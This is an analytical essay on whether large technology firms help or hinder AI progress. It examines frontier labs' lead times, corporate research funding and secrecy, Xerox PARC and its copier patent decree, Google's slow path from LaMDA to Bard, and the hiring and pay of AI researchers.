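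Google's results have gone up and down. Gemini 3 outperformed every rival when it came out in November 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind again, and its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google has since rejoined the leading group. Its spending also grew over the same period. The Next Web puts Alphabet's capital expenditure at $91.4 billion in 2025, with nearly twice as much planned for 2026. The increased spending alone could explain much of the progress, so the success of Gemini 3 is weak evidence that merging labs helps.

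Nolan's account also illustrates a drawback of having a single project. An engineer at the lab told her that in mid-2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals were pulling ahead in coding. A Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve at coding. When one group sets the priorities, a mistake like this affects all of a company's frontier work. Two groups might have chosen different priorities, though both would still have answered to a company that depended on search.

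Google may have been short of chips in 2023, but its hardware has since supported more than one frontier project. Google rents chips to Anthropic, which uses them to build a competitor to Gemini. Google could presumably have kept a second project of its own by renting out fewer chips.

DeepMind has become less separate from Google. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab from California, reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three engineers told Nolan that power was shifting to headquarters. Google denied this and said the lab would keep its research autonomy. Any proposal to separate the two now has to deal with a lab that is much more entangled with Google than it was when Google bought it in 2014.

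### How soon rivals matched each leader

If one lab had never existed, the field would have had to wait for someone else to make its advances. The time a rival took to match each leading model is a first estimate of that wait. The intervals below come from the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's capability index.

| Leading model | Developer | Released | First rival to score higher | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
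| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

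The average lead is seven weeks. Most of the score differences are smaller than the index's margin of error, so it is safer to say that the rivals drew level than that they moved ahead. Leads used to last longer. GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed in front for roughly a year. OpenAI released GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, in May 2024, and by October four rivals had equalled or narrowly beaten it on some tests (Fortune, 2024).

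If OpenAI had not released GPT-5 and every other lab had kept to its schedule, users would have waited 103 more days for a model as strong. Without Gemini 3 Pro, they would have waited 23 more days. No lab can copy a new model and train its own in two or three weeks, so where the gap was that short, the other lab must already have been developing its model.

If one lab had not existed, the others might not have kept to the same schedules. Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI into working faster, and without it OpenAI might have moved more slowly. But some of the missing lab's researchers and chips would have gone to its competitors and sped them up. Nobody has measured either of these opposing effects.

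A lab that contributes a new idea is harder to replace than one that contributes the latest model. All the models in the table rely on the transformer and on the kind of step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek followed OpenAI with its own reasoning model, R1, only about four months later.

There are signs that other groups would soon have developed something like the transformer too. Attention was already three years old when Google published its paper. A month earlier, Facebook researchers had published a translation system that used attention and, like the transformer, could process many words at once instead of one after another. It is less clear whether other groups would have found a design that worked as well at very large scale, and measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the transformer's value came from its performance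 at that scale.

How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the test. Epoch AI puts their average lag in 2026 at four months, up slightly from an earlier estimate of three. Its *Open-weight models* puts the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten where they are private. Developers can prepare for public questions, even unintentionally, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate.

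Matching a score is also easier than matching a product. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the stir it caused in January 2025. But they think GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic makes its money from.

Followers have managed this with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that Moonshot trained its earlier Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. Evidently, a developer does not need a large firm's profits to stay half a year behind. It is harder to tell whether one without access to such profits can make an advance first, and the table of advances has no clear example since 2015.

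### Whether company money narrows research

Large firms could also affect the range of ideas that researchers pursue. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, then traced 1.8 million citations from these papers and 2.3 million to them. The share of papers with company funding rose from less than 2% before 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

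The main comparisons cover 2018 to 2022:

| Measure | Company-funded | Publicly or charitably funded | No stated funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 4,801 | 25,190 | 19,820 |
| Median citations | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Mean citations | 304 | 171 | 49 |
| Average age of the work cited (years) | 4.79 | 4.92 | 5.03 |
| Citations going to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

Company-funded papers clearly attract more citations than publicly funded ones. The paper's best-known figure, that 12% of company-funded papers have a high impact compared with 4% of publicly funded ones, exaggerates the difference. It comes from dividing each group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) by the number of papers in the group. That ratio tends to fall as a group grows, even if the papers are equally good, and the publicly funded group was five times as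 large. The medians are a fairer comparison, but they may still reflect the topics and people that companies choose to fund more than the effect of the funding.

The evidence of insularity is much weaker than the title suggests. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average for all groups, but publicly funded papers and papers without a funder showed an even stronger preference for citing their own group. Company-funded papers also cited more recent work than unfunded papers did, but only by about three months.

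The study also covers funders other than large technology firms, because it counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. It could find only funding that researchers acknowledged, and Google's own staff often write papers without acknowledging their salaries as funding. The sample therefore probably includes many academics with company grants and misses much of the corporate labs' own work.

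In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) reviews work by Klinger and colleagues and by Frank and colleagues, who found that AI research had concentrated on fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. Houssard also analysed about 9,000 papers that came with computer code. Teams that mixed academics with company researchers chose questions closer to industry's and had more success with both their papers and their code. Academics who want to be read therefore have good reason to join such teams and study what the companies study.

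*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) finds that these mixed teams of university and company researchers were less common than expected in AI preprints from 2021 to early 2025. Universities still write most of the papers, even on foundation models, the large general-purpose models at the centre of the field. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 4,851 such papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies, although Google and Microsoft each published more than any single university.

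Research topics have narrowed, but large firms may not be the cause. Once the transformer worked better than the alternatives, researchers had reason to adopt it, whoever funded them. Independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic build much the same kind of model as Google.

### From open papers to secret methods

Google funded the invention of the transformer and published the design in 2017. OpenAI, which later became a competitor, built GPT-3 on it without paying Google and gained much of the benefit. No other advance in the table produced a larger spillover.

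Leading labs now disclose less about their models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how the company had trained it. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all withholding such details for several of their largest systems, and Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) found that the most capable models were now the least transparent. Companies made more than 90% of the year's notable models, so universities could not make up for the missing information with comparable systems of their own. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies are also moving away from conferences and releasing reports on their own websites without outside review.

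Secrecy has not kept well-funded rivals from catching up. All the short intervals between leading models came after the labs stopped publishing their main methods. Researchers still take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and competitors can learn from a model by studying its answers. DeepSeek also published how it trained R1, which gave everyone else a working method for training a reasoning model. Secrecy hurts universities and small companies more, because they can't afford to run the thousands of experiments needed to rediscover a method. No study has yet measured how much secrecy has slowed progress.

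Secrecy also distorts attempts to assign credit, because a count based on published papers, like that of Cottier and colleagues, omits methods that labs keep to themselves. Google's share of the innovations of 2023 therefore partly reflects how openly it used to publish, and a similar count for 2026 would miss much of what the leading labs have discovered since.

Independent labs are as secretive as Google, so ownership does not explain the shift towards secrecy. Competition explains it better. Google shared its research freely while nobody was using it to threaten the search business, and became more careful once somebody was. This complicates the case for breaking up the large firms, because more competitors could mean fewer published results. But several Chinese developers face fierce competition and still release their models and methods, apparently because openness helps them win users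 from better-known rivals.

The transformer is equally awkward for defenders of large labs. Nelson's case for research in broad, secure companies rested on benefits that spread well beyond the company. The transformer is an excellent example, but it dates from a time when Google published its best methods. If Google keeps its discoveries secret, it may still advance AI, but the rest of the field gains less from a policy that does not limit its profits.

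## When an invention threatens its owner's products

Google published the transformer in 2017, but the public could not use a Google chatbot built on it until March 2023, nearly four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Counting inventions does not capture this kind of delay. The replacement effect gives a dominant firm the most reason to hesitate when it decides whether to turn a discovery into a product, because research alone does not take customers away from its existing products.

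Reed Showalter, a government antitrust lawyer, and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist, call the resulting pattern "captured innovation". They argue that dominant technology firms invent a great deal but keep their inventions off the market for as long as they can. When the firms do release an invention, they tie it to one of their dominant products, even if it would do better on its own. Their examples are IBM, AT&T and Google. Showalter and Edelson argue that a firm can do harm this way without acting against its rivals, just as charging a monopoly price hurts customers without shutting anyone out.

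*Coopting Disruption* (2024) makes the related argument that customers of the large firms get small improvements to existing products and miss out on more fundamental inventions. Some of those inventions threaten the firm's main business, and a company used to a single source of income might not appreciate others. A new competitor quickly changes a firm's calculation about a threatening product, but does less to help managers who cannot see what an invention is worth.

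Three companies that fit a pattern cannot show how common the pattern is. Xerox is a useful check because Showalter and Edelson did not choose it as a case, and many people consider it the classic example of a company that wasted its inventions.

### What copier profits paid for

Xerox began as Haloid, a small maker of photographic equipment. Its Model 914 copier, launched in 1959, cost about $2,000 to make when a typical office copier sold for $300. Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined to market it. *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (Chesbrough and Rosenbloom, 2002) describes how Haloid got around this high cost by leasing the machine for $95 a month, which included 2,000 copies, and charging 4 cents for each additional copy.

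Customers turned out to make about 2,000 copies a day. Over 20 working days, that meant 40,000 copies and a bill of $1,615, so a machine could earn back its manufacturing cost in less than six weeks, before servicing costs. The company's revenue grew from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972. It held more than 2,000 patents and refused to license them to any other maker of plain-paper copiers. According to *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023), it still had close to 95% of that market in 1972.

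In 1970 Xerox used some of this money to open the Palo Alto Research Center, or PARC, in California. The researchers had generous budgets and could work on almost anything. By 1973 they had built the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical interface that let people work with windows and pictures instead of typing commands. They also invented the laser printer and Ethernet, a way to connect the computers in a building. PARC is among the best evidence that protected profits can pay for important research.

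### What Xerox sold and what it let go

Xerox began selling a high-speed laser printer in 1977, and Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that it created a "new, large and profitable business". Digital Tonto's blog post *How PARC Saved Xerox* describes the printer as a multi-billion-dollar product that soon outgrew the copier business. A blog is weak evidence for that figure, but if it is even roughly right, the printer alone could easily have paid for the lab.

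Xerox sold the laser printer even though it was the most likely of PARC's main inventions to replace the company's copiers. An office can print ten originals instead of copying one page ten times. The sale of the printer therefore counts against the view that Xerox was protecting its copiers. Like a copier, the printer earned Xerox more money when customers produced more pages, and the company's salespeople and technicians already knew how to sell and service such a machine.

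Xerox handled computers differently. It used the Alto mainly in its own offices and never made it an ordinary commercial product. In 1981 it brought out the Star, a workstation based on PARC's work, at $16,995. A system for three people, with the network and a shared printer, cost more than $100,000. Customers had to buy the whole system from Xerox and could not add other companies' equipment or software. Xerox sold computers much as it sold copiers, through its own sales force and mostly to very large companies.

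Apple took up the graphical interface and made it cheaper. Xerox had invested $1 million in Apple, and Xerox executives pushed PARC to give Apple's co-founder, Steve Jobs, a detailed demonstration because they hoped Apple would bring the ideas to market. Apple used them in the Lisa and then in the Macintosh, which sold for $2,495 in 1984. Microsoft later built a similar interface into Windows. Xerox gave the idea away partly on purpose, but it badly underestimated its value.

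Ethernet left Xerox in a similar way. Its inventor, Robert Metcalfe, grew impatient and left PARC in 1979 to found 3Com. Xerox deliberately licensed him the patents for a single payment of $1,000, because it wanted its printers and workstations to connect to computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation, and a shared standard would help. Charles Geschke and John Warnock left after arguing for more than a year with the head of Xerox's printing division, who could not see how the company would make money by opening up its software for describing printed pages. They founded Adobe and turned the idea into PostScript, which let many makes of printer reproduce the same fonts.

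The later market values of 3Com and Adobe are a poor measure of what Xerox lost. In June 2000, investors valued 3Com at about $17 billion and Adobe at more than $15 billion, while Xerox was worth about $13 billion, but technology shares were then near the top of a bubble. Neither company had succeeded by doing what Xerox would have done, either. At 3Com, Metcalfe sold network cards through independent dealers to owners of IBM's personal computers. Adobe's founders had planned to sell complete publishing systems, much as Xerox might have, until Jobs asked to license only the software.

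Chesbrough counted 35 companies that commercialised technology from Xerox's labs over two decades, and he and Rosenbloom studied six closely. Metaphor, which made software for searching company databases, followed Xerox in selling entire systems through its own sales force. IBM bought it in 1991 for less than investors had put in. LiveWorks, which made an electronic whiteboard, relied on Xerox's sales force and closed in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars. Xerox did better from Documentum, whose software organised large numbers of documents. Xerox owned more than 30% of the company when its shares began trading in 1996, and that stake was worth at least $97 million at the end of the first day.

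Chesbrough and Rosenbloom conclude that Xerox's managers judged each invention by whether it could make money in the way a copier did. The two researchers chose the six companies to illustrate a variety of approaches, so the cases make this explanation plausible but don't prove it. The management magazine strategy+business offers another explanation, that senior managers were too busy defending the copier business against Japanese competitors. Both explanations can be true, and neither requires that anyone at Xerox feared personal computers would displace copiers.

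Xerox therefore fits only part of the captured-innovation thesis. It tied PARC's computers to its established way of doing business, but there is little sign that it held them back to protect copier profits, and it readily sold the invention that came closest to threatening those profits. Xerox lost out mostly because its managers did not appreciate the value of PARC's work.

### The order that opened Xerox's copier patents

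A small, cheap copier is the more convincing example of a product that Xerox neglected in order to protect its income. Xerox's income depended on how many copies its customers made, so it kept building faster machines. David Kearns, a later chief executive, recalled that a slow copier meant "money plucked out of our pocket". A desktop machine would have earned little, and some customers might have chosen it over a large one. Xerox's patents kept other companies from filling the gap. Xerox sued IBM when IBM launched a plain-paper copier in 1970, and Litton Industries when Litton did the same in 1972.

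In late 1972, the FTC accused Xerox of monopolising the copier market. *Industry structure investigations* (Goetz and Schwartz, 2011) describes the charge that Xerox's patents were so extensive, complex and obscure that they eliminated effective competition. Xerox settled in 1975 through a consent decree that required it to license its American and foreign copier patents to anyone who asked. Each company got its first three licences free. After that, Xerox could charge royalties of up to 1.5% of the company's revenues. The decree also covered patents issued until 1981, but it applied only to copier technology, so it did not require Xerox to license PARC's work on computers.

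From 1972 to 1977, the price of plain-paper copiers fell by more than 30%, and Xerox's share of new installations dropped from nearly 100% to less than 20%. The decree did not cause all of this, since IBM and Litton had entered the market before it.

To isolate the decree's effect on invention, Mamrak compared narrow technical fields in which Xerox had owned a large share of the patents with related fields in which it had owned few or none. After 1975, other companies filed about 160 more American patent applications a year than this comparison would predict. That is an increase of only 1.4%, but the fields covered many products besides copiers. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no extra applications to about 315. In a separate test, inventors also began to cite the licensed patents more often than similar patents from other owners, which supports the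 direction of the result. Xerox filed roughly 16 to 30 fewer patents a year, a much smaller change than the central estimate for other companies.

Nearly all the additional patents came from established Japanese companies that already had experience with copiers. These companies concentrated on small desktop machines, and their patents increasingly used words associated with them. Mamrak found no clear increase in patenting by American companies. Mamrak thinks the success of the small copier suggests that society had missed out on some innovations while Xerox's patents protected its monopoly. American offices benefited from cheaper machines and more choice, although foreign companies did most of the new research.

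The 1956 Bell decree had produced no such gain in telephone equipment. *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a summary from Charles River Associates, the consultancy where Mamrak now works, attributes the difference to what kept competitors out of each market. Patents were the main barrier in copiers, while other barriers remained in telephones, where the Bell companies still bought only from Western Electric.

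### How much delay comes from protecting old products

It is hard to tell from company histories whether an established firm was slow because it feared for its existing sales, had become bureaucratic, or would have had to spend too much to develop the new product. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017), the economist Mitsuru Igami separated these explanations for makers of hard-disk drives by studying the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Everyone in the industry knew that smaller drives were coming and companies only had to decide when to make them, so the study concerns the step from a known technology to a product.

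In his 2013 draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami tries to explain why, across several generations of hard disk drives, only about half of the established makers ever moved to the next generation, and why those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

He first used prices and sales to estimate how much the new drives reduced demand for the old ones, and how profits changed with the number of competitors. He then estimated the development costs that best explained when companies entered. He used these estimates to simulate the industry's history again, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the draft's results. The gap is the difference between the share of newcomers and the share of established makers that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the first half of the period.

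| What the simulation changed | Gap in adoption (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 |
| Split each established maker into separate old-drive and new-drive companies | 5.3 |
| Removed the incentive to get ahead of rivals | 16.5 |
| Gave established makers and newcomers the same development costs | 51.7 |

Splitting the established companies removes about half of the gap with newcomers, because a separate maker of new drives has no old sales to lose. In the published version, Igami attributes at least 57% of the gap to the replacement effect, which the paper calls cannibalisation. The incentive to pre-empt rivals narrowed the gap. Igami also estimated that the established companies' development costs were less than half those of newcomers. They were slow despite this advantage, which weakens the popular explanation that large companies are simply clumsy.

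These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how companies predict each other's behaviour. We also cannot use the percentage to estimate how much of Google's delay came from fear for its search business. A 3.5-inch drive does the same job as a 5.25-inch drive, but a chatbot does only some of what a search engine does, and much that a search engine cannot.

Igami's work also does not imply that society should always want the new product sooner. Each company had to pay to develop its own version, and early adopters paid while few people wanted the drives. In the draft, he estimated these costs at $39.5 billion and the benefits to customers at $127.7 billion. He simulated several alternative policies and found it difficult to improve on what had happened.

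### How Google went from LaMDA to Bard

Google released BERT, a language model based on the transformer, in 2018 and began using it to interpret search queries the following year. Showalter and Edelson estimate that Google was then one of only two or three companies that already had enough data to train a successful large language model.

In 2020 Google trained LaMDA, a model designed for conversation, and kept improving it internally. It announced LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it as a product. The lead engineers quit in frustration that year and began similar work elsewhere. By 2023 everyone who wrote the transformer paper had left Google.

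People at Google had several reasons for waiting. According to press reports that Showalter and Edelson cite, senior managers worried that a chatbot would damage the company's reputation. Accuracy was a large part of this concern. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that wrong answers posed a greater risk to Google's reputation than to a small start-up's, so Google had to move more cautiously.

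The other worry was advertising. Google earns money when people click on the advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers directly gives them less reason to click on anything. Showalter and Edelson also point out that Google already had most of the search market, so a better way to search could win it few additional users. They consider the company's hesitation economically rational. But their account of its motives relies on news reports and inference from its incentives, so it doesn't show how much weight the managers gave to advertising compared with accuracy.

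OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's executives saw it as a threat to the company's existence and asked the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help with the response. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023 and later renamed it Gemini. In May 2024 it began placing summaries written by Gemini, called AI Overviews, above some search results. It also announced a Gemini search tool for Google Photos and promised to add the model to many other products.

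### How well the thesis fits Google

The speed of this response is the best evidence for captured innovation. Google had kept LaMDA from the public for more than two years, then released a chatbot within four months of a competitor's. It evidently had most of the necessary technology already, and the competitor's entry removed the benefit of waiting.

However, before ChatGPT's release, nobody knew whether ordinary people would put up with a chatbot that made frequent mistakes. Within weeks, Google could see that they would. A company that had waited only out of caution might therefore have changed its mind at the same time and just as quickly.

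OpenAI's record suggests that at least part of the delay had nothing to do with search. OpenAI had no search advertising to lose, yet it released ChatGPT almost two and a half years after GPT-3, having used human feedback in the meantime to make its models follow instructions better. The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, which let outside developers pay to use GPT-3 from 2020, while Google kept LaMDA to itself. Still, Google's fear for its profits could explain a delay of closer to two years than the full five between the transformer and ChatGPT.

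The concern about errors was also real. In November 2022, Meta, which had no search engine to protect, withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days of complaints that it produced convincing nonsense. When Google first showed Bard in February 2023, its promotional material included a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

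This kind of caution is partly tied to market power. Google had more to lose from a wrong answer because billions of people relied on its search engine, and their trust helped make it profitable. A start-up with no reputation could take the risk. Users faced the same delay, but it is harder to call that a harm to society if some of the waiting kept people from receiving false information. Showalter and Edelson suggest that courts could treat a firm's ability to hold back inventions as evidence of its market power. A judge who did so would have to work out whether the firm was protecting its profits or avoiding a bad product, and Google was probably doing both.

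Cost gave Google another reason to wait. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Google answered billions of searches a day without charging users, so even a small extra cost per search would have been a large expense in total. OpenAI had far fewer users at first, and its investors were willing to pay the cost of serving them.

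Another problem for the thesis is that Google published the transformer, whereas AT&T kept its answering machine secret. Showalter and Edelson's complaint is about products, so publication does not refute it, but publication greatly limits the damage that Google's hesitation could do, because users had to wait only until another company was ready. They would have less protection today, because Google now keeps many of its methods secret.

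The claim that Google ties its inventions to established products is better supported. Showalter and Edelson wrote in 2025 that, after releasing a chatbot, Google had only improved what it already offered, while OpenAI was trying to build new kinds of product. This was an exaggeration, since Google had been selling developers access to Gemini since December 2023, but AI Overviews and the additions to Google's other services fit the description. It is less clear that anyone lost out when Google added AI to search, because many people want answers where they already ask questions.

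Google's return to the front of AI development with Gemini 3 in November 2025 shows that its earlier hesitation did no lasting damage to its research. But by then it had competitors who would take its customers if it waited. Its recovery is therefore better evidence for the value of those competitors than for the idea that Google would have moved just as fast without them.

The feared collapse in search income has not happened either. Alphabet's revenue from search and related services was $162 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. It rose to $198 billion in 2024 and, according to results published in February 2026, to about $225 billion in 2025, the first full year with AI Overviews. Google may still have lost revenue to chatbots, since search might have grown faster without them. But the figures suggest that its managers overestimated the danger, or that putting AI into search was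 a good way to contain it. If the managers overestimated the danger, Google held back LaMDA partly to protect profits that a chatbot would not have destroyed.

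## Hiring, pay and departures of AI researchers

The engineers who led the LaMDA project quit when Google would not release the model. A company that keeps an invention off the market can easily lose the people who made it, unless it pays them enough to stay. Critics say the large firms pay to keep researchers across the whole field, hiring more talented people than they can use well and raising pay beyond what smaller companies can afford. Defenders answer that researchers get more done where they have more chips. They could add that many of these researchers leave anyway, and that some of the labs now competing with Google exist because they left.

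### When a hire counts as hoarding

The charge of talent hoarding can be tested by comparing what a researcher produces at a large firm with what she would have produced elsewhere. Suppose she would produce work worth 10 at a start-up. If a large firm hires her and she produces work worth 7, society loses 3. If she produces 15 because the firm has more computing power, the hire isn't hoarding, even if managers mainly wanted to keep her from a competitor.

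High pay for AI researchers is poor evidence of whether a large lab is hiring them to harm its rivals. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, so a researcher who could cut that bill by 1% would save it nearly $100 million in three months. The same 1% cut would save $100,000 at a start-up that spends $10 million a quarter. A large lab can therefore offer the same person far more because of the savings alone.

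But a firm may also pay well for someone whose ideas it does not intend to use. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023) models how this happens. Suppose a dominant firm earns 100 from its product, and an inventor has an idea for a better one that would earn 120 but cost 50 to develop. A start-up that developed the idea would make 70 and drive the dominant firm out of the market. The dominant firm would earn only 20 more by replacing its own product, so it would not spend 50 to develop the idea, but it would lose its whole 100 if the start-up went ahead. The start-up can offer the inventor at most 70, so the dominant firm can outbid it with 85, leave the idea unused and still keep 15.

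If the new product would earn 200 instead, the dominant firm would gain 100 by developing it, so it would hire the inventor and use the idea. The model therefore predicts that firms will hoard people with modest ideas more than people with breakthroughs. It assumes that only one inventor has the idea. In frontier AI, where rivals have often matched a leading model within weeks, a firm would have to hire people away from several labs at once to keep a product off the market, which would rarely be worth the money.

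### How concentrated AI hiring has become

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. It counts a move as an AI move if the job the worker left had an AI-related title or description. Across the three markets, the top tenth of the firms that hired any such workers hired 73.0% of them in 2022, up from 55.8% in 2010.

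AI hiring began unusually spread out across firms and has become more like hiring for other jobs, where the top tenth of firms accounted for about 83% throughout the period. The rise therefore doesn't by itself show that a few companies are cornering the market. Part of it may be arithmetic. When AI workers were rare, many of the firms that hired any probably hired only one or two, which kept their shares close together.

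Li and colleagues also ranked firms by how central they were to these moves, giving more weight to workers who came from firms that attracted many people. In an average year, 72.6% of the American firms in the top tenth for AI stayed there, compared with 90.5% outside AI. The turnover suggests that newcomers can break in, but it is weak evidence about the largest employers. The American network contained 2,255 firms in 2022, so its top tenth had more than 200 members, and firms near the cut-off could enter and leave while the leaders stayed the same. The five most central firms that year were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple.

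Past AI hiring seems to help a firm hire more, though only slightly. By the study's estimates, an American firm with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones. For hires outside AI, the figure was 1.95.

The records have serious limits as evidence about frontier research. They stop in 2022, before the rush to hire researchers that followed ChatGPT, and they cover AI jobs in general, including robotics and automation. They also leave out companies that are not publicly traded, so they do not show a researcher's move from Google to OpenAI.

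More recent figures are rougher. Huxiu's *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Meta may well have wanted to keep researchers from its rivals, but by this count its hiring did not make up for departures. In the same count, Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and its typical researcher had been there for less than ten months.

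### Inventors who join large companies

Akcigit and Goldschlag tested their model by linking American patents to the job histories of about 760,000 inventors in all industries. They compared companies less than six years old with companies more than 20 years old that had at least 1,000 employees. The older group's share of inventors rose from 49% in 2000 to 57% in 2016.

Inventors who join large, established companies may differ from those who join young companies, so the economists paired inventors who changed jobs in the same quarter, worked in the same sector, were close in age and had similar records over the previous four years. In each pair, one inventor joined each kind of company between 2005 and 2012.

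After the move, the inventors at established companies earned 12.6% more than their twins. They filed about 6% fewer patent applications, and other inventors cited their patents about 12% less. Their patents also cited their employer's earlier patents more often, which usually indicates smaller improvements to existing technology. Goldschlag's later summary, *Older and Large Firms Produce More Patents* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026), gives a smaller gap of about 4% in the number of patents.

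These results fit the model, but they are easy to overstate because patenting fell after a move to either kind of company. From the paper's estimates, applications fell by roughly 21% among inventors who joined young companies and 27% among those who joined established ones. Much of the drop common to both groups probably came from choosing inventors who had recently patented, since few people keep up the output of their best years. Only the extra six percentage points at established companies could be due to hoarding.

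Akcigit and Goldschlag say that they have not shown cause and effect. They found no sign that age or promotion into management explained the gap, but inventors who want a quieter life might still prefer large companies. Large companies may also keep more inventions secret. And a company that sells more units earns more from each improvement, so it could reasonably pay an inventor more for fewer patents.

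The economists roughly calculate that the shift towards established companies since 2000 raised the number of patent applications by 0.6% and cut citations by 5.3%. That would be a real but modest loss. The fall in the number of companies founded by inventors may matter more, because these companies start larger than others and grow faster. About 0.64% of inventors founded a business in 2000, and by 2015 the annual rate had fallen by 44%. Better pay at big companies could explain some of the decline, but nobody has shown how much.

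### Professors who leave universities

The best evidence on AI researchers specifically concerns academics. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) tracks about 60,700 researchers through the affiliations on their papers and identifies about 4,750 who moved from academia to industry. Highly cited researchers and those who worked on deep learning were more likely to make that move.

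The study matched each of these people with a similar researcher who stayed, and assigned the stayer an imaginary moving date at the same career stage. Movers rose about five percentile points in the citation rankings relative to stayers. In an analysis that let the effect change over time, the gain started at about eight points and shrank by 0.7 points a year, so it would take ten or eleven years to disappear.

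The evidence from the first decade goes against hoarding, because the academics who moved to industry had more influence there than their counterparts had at universities. The later decline could mean that companies gradually moved them towards product work, or that they were doing equally good research but publishing less of it. We can't tell which from citations. The study also doesn't show whether the same people would have done even better at a start-up.

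Citations also don't measure teaching. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. In 149 cases the professor took a job in industry, and in the other 62 founded a start-up. Gofman and Jin then examined 504 graduates of these universities who went on to found AI companies.

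One study compared universities by how many tenured AI professors they had lost. An increase in departures of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between universities, was associated with nearly 5% fewer AI founders among students who graduated four to six years later. The companies that students did found raised 20% less early funding, about $1.66 million less on average.

The timing supports the idea that these students missed out on knowledge. Departures one to three years before graduation made no clear difference, presumably because the students had already learned from the professor. Students who graduated four to six years after a departure had mostly arrived too late to do so. Gofman and Jin found no similar decline in other information-technology start-ups from the same universities, so a general slump there is an unlikely explanation. They also found no sign that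 the best doctoral students had gone elsewhere. Nor is it likely that the professors hired would-be founders for their new employers, since it is hard to see why they would have preferred students they had never taught. The published version (2024) reaches the same conclusion.

A fair test of hoarding has to count the lost teaching. Even if a professor does better research at Google than at a university, society may be worse off if enough students learn less. But breaking up Google would not send professors back to teaching, because independent labs hire them too. IT168's *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界* (2026) cites *The Atlantic*'s count of more than 80 professors whom Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had hired from American universities over the past few years.

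### What large offers cost a start-up

Pay at the top of the field jumped in mid-2025, when Meta recruited for its new Superintelligence Labs. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports packages worth up to $300 million over four years. The offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for shares that recruits gave up by leaving their employers. Reports of $100 million signing bonuses are more doubtful. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that Meta was making huge offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

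Most offers are much smaller. In August 2026 IT168 reported that senior DeepMind researchers were paid $500,000 to $2 million a year and that the average stock award at OpenAI was about $1.5 million. Annual packages for elite specialists in China have reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). These figures come second-hand from the trade press, and some are probably inflated.

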